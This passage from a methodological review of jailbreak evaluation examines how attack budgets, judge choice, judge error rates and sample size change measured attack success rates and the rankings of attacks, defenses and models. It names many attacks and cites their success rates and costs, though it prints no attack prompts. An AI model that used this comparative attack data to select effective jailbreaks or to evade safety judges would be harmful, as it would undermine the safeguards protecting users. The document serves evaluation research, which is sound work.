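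| GPTFuzzer | 5.6 | 17.4 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 39.8 |
| Mean of the eight | 10.4 | 32.0 | 39.8 | 53.0 | 65.7 |

PAIR ranks last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. TAP leads Best-of-N until they tie at 30 calls, after which Best-of-N leads. Simple methods can also outperform complicated ones. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates that present the request as a programming task, reached a 91.2 percent success rate within eight calls. Every method in the table except ReNeLLM scored lower, even with 100 calls.

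ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task, has the highest success rate at every budget here, but it does no better than TAP on newer models. On GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a different judge, ReNeLLM averaged 35.3 percent after 20 calls, practically the same as TAP's 35.0 percent. A new attack that He and colleagues built after seeing their first results reached 70.3 percent on these three models.

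The published figures also imply a reversal between two target models. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N broke 96 percent of 200 HarmBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 93 percent on the 70B version, so the larger model looks slightly safer. But the attack used an average of 27.4 calls per request on the smaller model and only 23.0 on the larger one, counting 100 for each request that never succeeded. This average has a simple relation to ASR:

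average calls = (1 − ASR@0) + (1 − ASR@1) + … + (1 − ASR@99),

where ASR@b is the share of requests that succeed within b calls, because a request uses another call for every budget at which it is still unbroken. If the larger model had been at least as safe at every budget up to 99, its average could not have been lower. There must therefore be smaller budgets at which the larger model was *less* safe. The JailbreakBench results have the same pattern, with success rates of 95 and 88 percent and averages of 32.8 and 29.6 calls. Like defense B, the larger model seems to have more requests that break quickly and more that hold out.

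Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested budgets for multi-turn attacks in *MT-JailBench*. These attacks can use their budget to add turns, retry a turn, or restart with a new strategy. *MT-JailBench* divides every attack into five parts: the strategy, the prompt generator, the judge, the procedure for repairing failed prompts, and the rules for when to continue, retry, restart or stop. Researchers can then swap one part or impose the same limits on all attacks.

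For the budget experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. In one condition, each attack used the settings from its original paper, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the other, every attack was limited to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. These are the results for GPT-5.

| Attack | Original settings, up to 50 exchanges | Common limits, up to 10 exchanges |
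|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% |

Under the tighter limits, Chain of Attack loses first place to Foot-In-The-Door, and Crescendo overtakes ActorBreaker. Success rates fell most for attacks that backtrack or switch strategies when they fail. Each attack kept its own judge, so the drop in an attack's success rate is better evidence than the ranking. Crescendo's small gain is probably noise, since looser limits shouldn't make the same attack less successful.

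The order of the target models was more stable. The change of budget lowered the mean success rate across the five attacks by 13 to 17 points on each of the four models, but GPT-5 remained the safest, followed by Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The last two were within about a point of each other under both budgets.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues counted complete runs of an attack instead of exchanges. They compared the prompt generators of Crescendo and X-Teaming and kept the other parts the same. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming's improved more slowly but ended at a similar level, so Crescendo's would have ranked clearly higher in a test limited to two runs but not in a longer one.

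### A reversal with more than one cause

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing both attacks' budgets, though the result is easy to overinterpret. At first, DeepInception had one response per request and succeeded on 32 percent of requests, while a rewriting attack had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64 percent. In the follow-up, DeepInception had five responses per request and succeeded on 66 percent, while the rewriting attack had one search of up to five rounds and succeeded on 16 percent.

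Both attacks now had up to five candidate responses, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of responses. Cutting rewriting from five searches to one also removed four of its starting points. Each revision builds on the one before, so this changes which prompts the attack tries. Rewriting also calls a model to revise prompts and check for refusals, so the two methods still used different amounts of computation.

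The results are consistent with a simple model of retries. If each of five independent searches had a 16 percent chance on every request, at least one would succeed 58 percent of the time, close to the observed 64 percent. For DeepInception, a 32 percent chance on every request would give 85 percent after five attempts. The observed rate was lower, at 66 percent, as would be expected if some requests are much harder than others. But with 50 requests and one run, these comparisons are only suggestive. A better experiment would keep both attacks unchanged and record the success rate after each response.

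### Averages over methods with different budgets

In many papers, as in the main experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, each attack has its own attempt budget. The mean then combines one-shot ASR for some methods with best-of-K ASR for others. It corresponds to an attacker who picks a method at random and tries once with some methods but up to K times with others.

Giving attacks unequal budgets can reverse their ranking. TAP beats PAIR at every budget in the table from He and colleagues, but a paper that allowed PAIR 100 calls and TAP only ten would report success rates of 54.4 percent for PAIR and 45.2 percent for TAP. The mean success rate of all eight attacks also depends heavily on budget, rising from 10.4 percent with one call to 65.7 percent with 100 on the same models.

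Even when every defense faces the same attempt budgets, giving some methods more attempts than others can change the ranking. Suppose a test uses ten methods. Each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of breaking a request under defense A, while under defense B every attempt breaks the same 5 percent of requests, so retries don't help. With one attempt per method, A ranks first, with a mean success rate of 2 percent against B's 5 percent. If one method gets 20 attempts instead, it breaks 33.2 percent of requests under A. That method then supplies almost two thirds of A's total and raises A's mean to 5.1 percent. B's mean stays at 5 percent, so B now ranks first.

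Giving every attack the same number of calls removes this effect, but the number chosen still favors some attacks over others. An attack that learns from the target's answers can't do so with only one call, which helps explain why PAIR starts in last place. If the budget is 100 calls, a set of eight fixed templates uses only eight of them. The budget should therefore be based on the threat model, and be much higher for a model that anyone can download than for a service that closes suspicious accounts.

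### Calls, computation, time and money

An "attempt" can mean a new version of a prompt or another response to the same version. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a mathematical model of Best-of-N attacks, has separate symbols for the number of altered versions and the number of responses to each. Ten versions with one response each and one version with ten responses both use ten target calls, but they may not succeed equally often.

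Attacks that make the same number of target calls can also require very different amounts of work. On Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM broke 60 percent of JailbreakBench requests with a budget of one target call, but it called its helper model an average of 17.5 times per request. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls but only 7.1 helper calls. ReNeLLM has the advantage if the provider watches every message, while PAIR may be cheaper if the attacker pays for the helper model and can query the target freely. As He and colleagues acknowledge, counting target calls also leaves out the length and price of the messages and the labor of writing templates.

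The difference is greater for token optimization. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, GCG ran 250 steps with 512 candidates per step, then got one response for the judge to score. Its budget is one if we count final responses and 128,000 if we count candidate suffixes. Counting computation would include the search for a suffix, but it would also treat an hour of private optimization the same as an hour of sending suspicious messages to a company's servers.

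Time is another possible unit. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system they examined, so the success rate was 100 percent for each. But the time they needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, a 42-fold increase that the success rate does not show. Hours of expert work are hard to compare between teams, though.

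FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 random and 500 expert-chosen combinations of 67 publicly known or in-house attack techniques. It looked for *universal* jailbreaks, which succeed on at least 75 percent of the requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert's included 385 and 231. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

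The headline costs, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Each is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain. The tests found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, so the technical report doesn't support the claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the $58 attack works across every domain.

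A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost to find the first. Their imagined attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on up to 103 requests. The estimate is roughly

price per response × responses per combination × combinations tried,

with a correction that raises the cost when the successful combinations are variants of one idea. The screening saves a great deal. If 5 percent of combinations pass it, the attacker needs about 13 responses per combination instead of 103.

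Grok's weakest domain depends on which measure is used. Cyber has the lowest average cost, at $24. But the estimated cost of the first jailbreak is highest in cyber, at $206, and lowest in chemical weapons, at $102, among the four domains in which the search succeeded. An attacker who skips the screening would pay $719 for the chemical domain. The order of the models is much more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their estimate, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest of the four models to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

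For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models without a universal jailbreak, the lower bound of about $14,200 comes from the size of the search. If 1,000 random combinations contain no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence, and the bound is the expected cost of a search at that success rate. It applies to random search with FAR.AI's tools, and because it is the same for both models, it can't be used to rank them. The tests also excluded attacks that repeatedly adapt to the target, which Timm and colleagues describe as often more effective against strong defenses.

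An attacker can also succeed for less than the expected cost. The attacker tries one combination after another, so the best-of-K formula applies, with combinations in place of responses. If each combination has the same small chance of working, an attacker who can afford only a tenth of the expected cost still succeeds about 10 percent of the time. The estimate is also proportional to the price of a response, so a developer that halved its prices would halve the measured cost of a jailbreak without weakening any safeguard. Expected cost is therefore more useful for estimating who can afford an attack than for tracking how well a defense works over time.

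### Success against budget as a curve

Researchers can plot the share of requests broken against the number of attempts instead of choosing one budget. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such curves for repeated requests, and He and colleagues publish them for their attacks. If one defense's curve lies below another's everywhere, that defense is better at every tested budget. If the curves cross, the ranking reverses at the crossing point, which for the invented defenses A and B is between two and three attempts.

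To plot attack success against attack budget, evaluators still have to choose a judge, a set of requests and a unit for the horizontal axis. If they use several attack methods, they also have to decide how to divide the budget among them, because ten calls to the best method and one call to each of ten methods can give different results. But with a curve, they don't have to choose between a reassuring one-shot figure and an alarming best-of-100 figure, which can both come from the same model.

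The data for a curve cost little extra if researchers already draw many responses per request. Suppose a request succeeded c times in n independent attempts. The chance that a random selection of K of those attempts includes at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. With two successes in 100 attempts and K = 10, this gives 19.1 percent. Averaging over requests gives an unbiased estimate of best-of-10 ASR, and the same data provide every other point up to 100. A paper that publishes c and n for each request therefore lets readers choose the budget themselves. For an adaptive attack, whose attempts have a fixed order, the paper should instead publish the attempt at which each request first succeeded.

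Extending the curve beyond n is much riskier. A request with no success in 100 attempts may be impossible to break, or it may have a 1 percent chance per attempt, in which case 100 failures in a row happen 37 percent of the time. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of success would be zero in the first case and nearly 100 percent in the second. Researchers can extend the curve by assuming a shape for the distribution of p. *Depth, Not Breadth* tried a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, and found that a single Beta distribution could not represent its mixture of very easy and very hard requests.

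## How the judge changes the ranking

Two judges can score the same responses very differently. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five frontier models from different companies to grade 6,840 jailbreak attempts. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5 percent of them harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0 percent harmful, and the other three judges fell between 58 and 66 percent. Judges make more mistakes on some attacks and models than on others, and these differences can reverse a ranking. A strict judge would leave the ranking unchanged if it lowered every rate by the same factor.

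### Kinds of judge and definitions of success

The simplest judge is a program that searches each response for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but", and counts a success if it finds none. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a response can avoid every phrase on the list and still be useless to an attacker.

A *trained classifier* is a model that learns from labeled examples, so the labels determine what it counts as success. HarmBench's classifier checks for a clear attempt at the requested behavior, while guard models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard check for harmful content. These criteria can give different results because a response can be offensive without answering the request, or answer a dangerous request in neutral language. *Depth, Not Breadth* compared WildGuard with a judge that checks whether the response completes the task. On the same stored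 responses, WildGuard inflated the apparent success of encoding and code attacks by 41 to 68 percent.

A *prompted language model* is a general chat model given grading instructions. In JailbreakBench, the model gives a single overall verdict. In JailbreakRadar, it checks three conditions: the response must add something to the prompt, provide some of the requested information or express willingness to provide it, and stay relevant. JADES, a newer method, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

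Human judgments are the usual reference for checking the other three kinds, but human labelers also need a definition of success. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't work. Timm and colleagues counted generic or hedged responses as failures, and for technical requests they required enough detail for an expert to assess. A vague answer to a chemistry question could therefore be a success in one study and a failure in the other, without any labeler making a mistake.

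### StrongREJECT

The best-known attempt to measure usefulness is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43 percent of the time against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most of the responses were empty or incoherent. Their judge is a language model that decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is:

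score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The other two ratings, specificity and convincingness, run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to between 0 and 1. A response that isn't a refusal scores the average of the two, so a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness give (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. Every refusal scores 0, as does a response with the lowest rating on both scales.

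Turning these scores into an ASR requires a threshold, which can change the ranking. Suppose every response under defense A scores 0.5, while under defense B, 30 percent of responses score 1 and the rest score 0. If a success must score above 0.5, as in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, A has an ASR of 0 percent and B has an ASR of 30 percent. But A is worse by average score, at 0.5 against 0.3 for B.

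Souly and colleagues compared several judges with the median rating of five people on 1,361 responses. In the next table, bias is the judge's average score minus the human average, with scores ranging from 0 to 1. The rank correlation measures how closely the judge and the people agreed on the order of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

| Judge | Bias | Rank correlation with people |
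|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT instructions | +0.012 | 0.846 |

The search for refusal phrases tended to put the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues found that this is probably because jailbreaks that are good at preventing refusals also tend to make the model less capable. They tested this on Dolphin, a model without safety training, where a jailbreak has no refusals to overcome but can still affect the quality of the answer. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. A judge that checks only for refusals therefore overrates these jailbreaks the most.

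Structured grading also did best in more recent tests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses, using the same language model for the five judges that needed one. JADES did best on both sets, followed by StrongREJECT and then HarmBench's classifier. The two sets come from the papers that introduced JADES and JailMeter, another of the six judges, so JADES may have had an advantage on the set from its own paper.

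Mu's results also show why a judge's overall success rate is a poor check of its accuracy. On the second set, people counted 73 of 330 responses as successes, or 22 percent. The published accuracy and precision imply that JailbreakBench's judge counted about 85, or 26 percent. The totals are close, but about 30 of those 85 were wrong, and the judge missed about 18 real successes. Most of these errors canceled out in the total, but they might not cancel within a single attack or model.

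### From judge errors to a measured rate

Let *a* be the share of responses that truly succeed under the chosen definition. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of true successes that it counts as successes, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Of 1,000 responses, 1,000a are true successes, and the judge counts TPR × 1,000a of them. It also counts FPR × 1,000(1 − a) of the failures. Adding these and dividing by 1,000 gives

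expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

The expected measured ASR is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a, where a is the true success rate. It rises linearly from FPR when no attack succeeds to TPR when every attack does. For a strong defense, most of the measured rate can therefore be false positives. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword judge and a GPT-4 judge with human labels on 100 responses. Both missed 13.2 percent of true successes, but the keyword judge had a false positive rate of 53.2 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for GPT-4. At a true success rate of 10 percent, the expected ASR would be 56.6 percent with the keyword judge and 13.0 percent with GPT-4.

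If the judge's error rates are the same for every defense, and its true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate, the defenses stay in the same order but the differences between their scores shrink. If the error rates vary between defenses, even equally safe systems can get different scores. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems get different scores although both have a true attack success rate of 50 percent and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each.

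| System | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Half of each system's responses are harmful, but the measured attack success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for B. The 14-point difference arises because the judge misses more of A's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones. Reporting the judge's accuracy for each system wouldn't reveal this, because it is 80% for both.

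A judge's error rate can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models. In Timm and colleagues' check of 600 human-labeled responses, the judge's false positive rate was 4.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3 percent for every other model. That difference is too small to explain the large gaps between models on their leaderboard.

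### Errors that differ by attack family

A judge's random errors even out in a large enough sample, but its systematic errors remain in the average unless overestimates in some attack families happen to match underestimates in others. If a judge overestimates the success of encoding attacks and is accurate on the rest, the average is too high.

Suppose the judge's error rates depend on the attack family but are the same for every defense. For defenses A and B, the expected difference between their measured averages is then the sum over families of

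weight × (TPR − FPR) × (B's true rate − A's true rate).

The baseline of false positives that both defenses share cancels out of this comparison, but the judge multiplies each family's weight by its TPR − FPR on that family. A judge that is less accurate on one family reduces that family's weight, even in a paper that reports an equally weighted mean.

This can reverse the ranking in the earlier example of token optimization and rewriting. Suppose the judge has a true positive rate of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent on token optimization, but rates of 70 and 10 percent, respectively, on rewriting.

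| | Token optimization | Rewriting | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, true rate | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| B, true rate | 30% | 20% | 25.0% |
| A, expected ASR | 9.5% | 40% | 24.8% |
| B, expected ASR | 32% | 22% | 27.0% |

B is better on average, but A's average looks better because the judge misses many successful attacks in the family where A is weak. The ranking within each family is still correct.

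A defense can also change the judge's errors by changing how the model writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* mentions Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce incoherent text when it would otherwise give a harmful answer. A judge that mistakes this text for compliance would count blocked attacks as successful ones. The false positives would then no longer cancel, and the ranking within a single family could be wrong too.

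*A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human-labeled responses to compare judges across attacks and models. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's agreement with people ranged from 45 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 58 percent for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Guessing would get 50 percent, because the comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The paper concludes that judges do only slightly better than guessing.

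The results are good evidence that judges are unreliable in doubtful cases, and that their reliability there varies by attack and model. They don't measure accuracy over all responses, because people labeled only those that a StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged as harmful. This left out most ordinary refusals, which judges usually classify correctly.

### Correcting for known error rates

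If TPR and FPR are known, one can solve the error formula for the true rate:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimating the two error rates from a human-labeled sample. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the correction gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) for the first system and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) for the second, both 50 percent.

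To try it on real data, we can use *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), which ran four judges on 596 human-labeled responses from HarmBench's validation set. *Precision* is the share of attacks the judge marks as successful that people also mark as successful, and *recall* is another name for TPR. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share counted as successful |
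|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The three prompted models are small and old, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the table doesn't show that classifiers are generally better than prompted models. But anyone who used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge would report an ASR of 8 percent when the true figure is 45 percent.

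Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision. For HarmBench's classifier, this gives 44 percent, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-7B, it also gives 8 percent, because the correction removes false positives but doesn't restore missed successes. Gao acknowledges this limit.

Precision also depends on how many responses truly succeed. HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged about 16 percent of the failures in Gao's sample. If its error rates stay the same against a defense with a true rate of 5 percent, the expected ASR is about 20 percent. Multiplying that by the old precision gives 17 percent, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 5. A precision-based correction therefore needs new labels for each defense, and the gap between the two corrections is largest for the defenses that work best.

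The Rogan–Gladen correction requires TPR to exceed FPR (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). If the two are close, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies every error in the estimates. For example, if the true rate is 20 percent, uncertainty from the 100 human labels would give the GPT-4 judge from *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* a 95 percent interval of roughly 20 ± 6 points, even with an unlimited number of test responses. The interval for the same paper's keyword judge would be about 20 ± 30 points, which is too wide to be useful for most comparisons.

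A small sample can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected four rates using a false positive rate estimated from only three labels, and three of the corrected rates were negative.

The error rates must also come from responses like the ones in the test. Maple and colleagues used a panel of judges that, compared with human labels, missed 16.4 percent of hazardous responses and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. But their benchmark reported only 18.65 percent unsafe responses under attack. With those error rates, the panel would be expected to flag at least 37.9 percent of responses even if all of them were safe, and correcting the reported rate gives an impossible −42 percent. The labeled responses were probably harder to judge than a typical response from the benchmark, so their error rates don't apply to it.

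One could instead estimate separate error rates for each combination of defense and attack. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 30 percent needs about 200 labels for a 95 percent interval less than 10 points wide, when the measured rate is 30 percent. Ten defenses and eight attacks would then require 16,000 labels, which would cost about $29,000 at the rate Souly and colleagues paid ($2,500 for 1,361 responses). Sharing labels between defenses is cheaper, but it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains.

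### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, from October 2026, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 requests for each model. The first judge searched for refusal phrases. The second was a classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained on pairs of responses in which people had chosen the more helpful and harmless one. The third was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with StrongREJECT's instructions. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded, averaged over the three models.

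| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Sample dialogues | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Mean | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

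Translation into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, ranks first under the first two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 were just the request translated back into English. These responses contained no refusal but gave no help with the request.

The classifier gives a higher attack success rate than the Qwen3 judge for translation and PAIR but a lower rate for the other six attacks, including a rate of zero for DeepInception. Neither judge is therefore consistently stricter, and multiplying all of one judge's rates by the same factor could not reproduce the other's.

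Changing the judge reversed the order of some attacks but not the aggregate order of the models. Averaged over the eight attacks, Llama 2 had the lowest success rate under all three judges, followed by Qwen3-8B and then Vicuna. Llama 2's lead over Qwen3-8B ranged from 29 points with refusal phrases to 3 with the classifier. On PAIR alone, Llama 2 was the least safe of the three models under the classifier but the safest under the other two judges. A paper that used only PAIR could therefore have ranked these models differently by changing the judge.

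The attack results also affect how specialized defenses rank. Suppose one filter blocks every translated request, another blocks every PAP prompt, and neither affects any other attack. These would be the mean success rates over all eight attacks.

| Filter | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Blocks translation | 56.3% | 12.2% | 26.5% |
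| Blocks PAP | 60.6% | 19.2% | 20.3% |

The translation filter looks better than the PAP filter under the first two judges, but under the third it looks almost worthless and the PAP filter looks much better.

Without human labels for all the responses, the experiment can't establish which judge is most accurate. The Qwen3 judge has a more relevant definition of success than the search for refusal phrases, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure its error rates, and the published accuracy of StrongREJECT applies to a different model. The same Qwen3 model wrote the PAP prompts and guided PAIR's search, which might have favored those attacks. When an attack produced several responses, a separate program chose the one the classifier scored, so some of the differences may come from that choice.

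### Attacks that use their own judges

Many automated attacks have a built-in judge that decides whether to retry or stop. If a paper reports that judge's verdict as the result, a lenient judge makes the attack look stronger. Zhang and colleagues compared the self-reported success rates of five multi-turn attacks with the share of requests on which three judges all confirmed success.

| Attack | GPT-4o, own judge | GPT-4o, all three | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, all three |
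|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 81.1% | 20.8% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 12.0% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 35.2% | 25.8% |

On GPT-4o, Foot-In-The-Door falls from just behind X-Teaming to last place. The two attacks whose success rates fall the most, Foot-In-The-Door and Chain of Attack, both use a judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict. The other three use a five-point scale, and their rates fall much less. When success rates are averaged over the five attacks, the four target models keep the same order by either measure, as they did when the budget changed.

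The confirmed rate may differ from the true one. Requiring unanimity removes false positives but adds misses. If three independent judges each recognize 80 percent of true successes, all three will agree on only about 51 percent of them. An attack guided by a lenient judge may also stop at a response that the other judges reject, when it could have continued and gotten a better one. The drop for Foot-In-The-Door may therefore make the attack look weaker than it would be with a stricter judge guiding it.

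Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with people. Judges with similar training may make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than a calculation that assumes independent judges would suggest.

### False positives over many attempts

Most tests of a judge score one response at a time. In best-of-K testing, the judge scores K responses to each request, and one false positive is enough for the request to count as broken. If a defense blocks every attack and each response has an independent chance f of being a false positive, the chance that a request is wrongly counted as broken is 1 − (1 − f)^K.

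| False positive rate | 1 response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 86.7% |

If a judge wrongly counts 2 percent of failed attacks as successes, which is a low rate for a judge, a perfect defense would have an expected best-of-50 ASR of 64 percent. To keep that defense's expected ASR below 5 percent, the judge would have to misjudge no more than about one failure in 1,000 with 50 responses per request, or about one in 7,600 with 392.

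This can reverse the ranking of two defenses. Suppose one defense lets through every attempt on 20 percent of requests and refuses the rest in fixed wording that the judge always recognizes. Another blocks every attempt but produces odd text that the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of the time. With one attempt per request, the measured attack success rate is 20 percent for the first defense and 2 percent for the second. With 50 attempts, the first stays at 20 percent, but the second rises to 64 percent even though it has never given a harmful answer.

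The independence assumption makes this a pessimistic case. If the judge always misjudges the same 2 percent of requests, the false success rate stays at 2 percent however many attempts there are. Real errors probably fall between these extremes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a case consistent with this mechanism. Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest measured ASR of the attacks in one comparison, but the lowest after multiplying by the judge's precision. The exact corrected order is uncertain because people had labeled only flagged responses, so the correction couldn't account for successes that the judge missed. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response independently has a 20 percent chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one shows the request was really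 broken is 20 percent with one flagged response and 89 percent with ten.

Checking flagged responses by hand is more direct, and the reviewer can stop after confirming one success per request. For 100 requests, that might mean reading a few hundred responses instead of all 5,000 from a best-of-50 test. Hand-checking removes most false positives but can't find successes that the judge missed.

When a rule requires many successes, such as the 75 percent threshold for a universal jailbreak, occasional false positives can hardly lift a jailbreak over the threshold, but missed successes can keep it below. Timm and colleagues' judges missed 33 percent of true successes in biology and 11.4 percent in cyber. If the biology miss rate applied to every technique, one that worked on every biology request would score about 67 percent on average and usually fall short of the threshold. This may partly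 explain why they found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

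## Random seeds, sample size and the uncertainty of a ranking

Collecting more data reduces random error but doesn't remove a judge's systematic errors. Most jailbreak tests are small enough that random error alone can determine which of two similar defenses ranks higher.

### Four sources of random variation

According to Maple and colleagues, an attack success rate can change when someone repeats a test because of randomness in the attack, the target model's answers or the judge. The choice of requests can also change the rate.

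| Source | What can change | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of requests | Another set would contain easier or harder requests | Test new requests, or resample the old ones |
| The attack's random start | The search finds a different prompt | Rerun the whole attack with a new seed |
| Decoding | The model answers the same prompt differently | Draw new responses to the stored prompts |
| Judge inconsistency | The judge scores the same response differently | Judge the stored responses again |

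A complete rerun with new seeds shows the combined effect of the last three sources, but not the effect of the choice of requests, which can be the largest. Suppose that 10 percent of all possible requests always succeed, 20 percent succeed half the time and the rest never do, so the true success rate is 20 percent. In a test of 100 requests, the measured rate would vary by about ±4 points across reruns on the same requests and by about ±8 points across tests on newly drawn requests.

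Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula:

variance of the score = (variance between requests + average variance within a request) / number of requests.

In the example, this is (0.11 + 0.05) / 100. Drawing more responses per request reduces only the 0.05, so even unlimited reruns would leave an uncertainty of ±6.5 points.

### Measured variation between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labeled the answers as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 1.0, between 13 and 24 percent of requests got more than one label, depending on the model.

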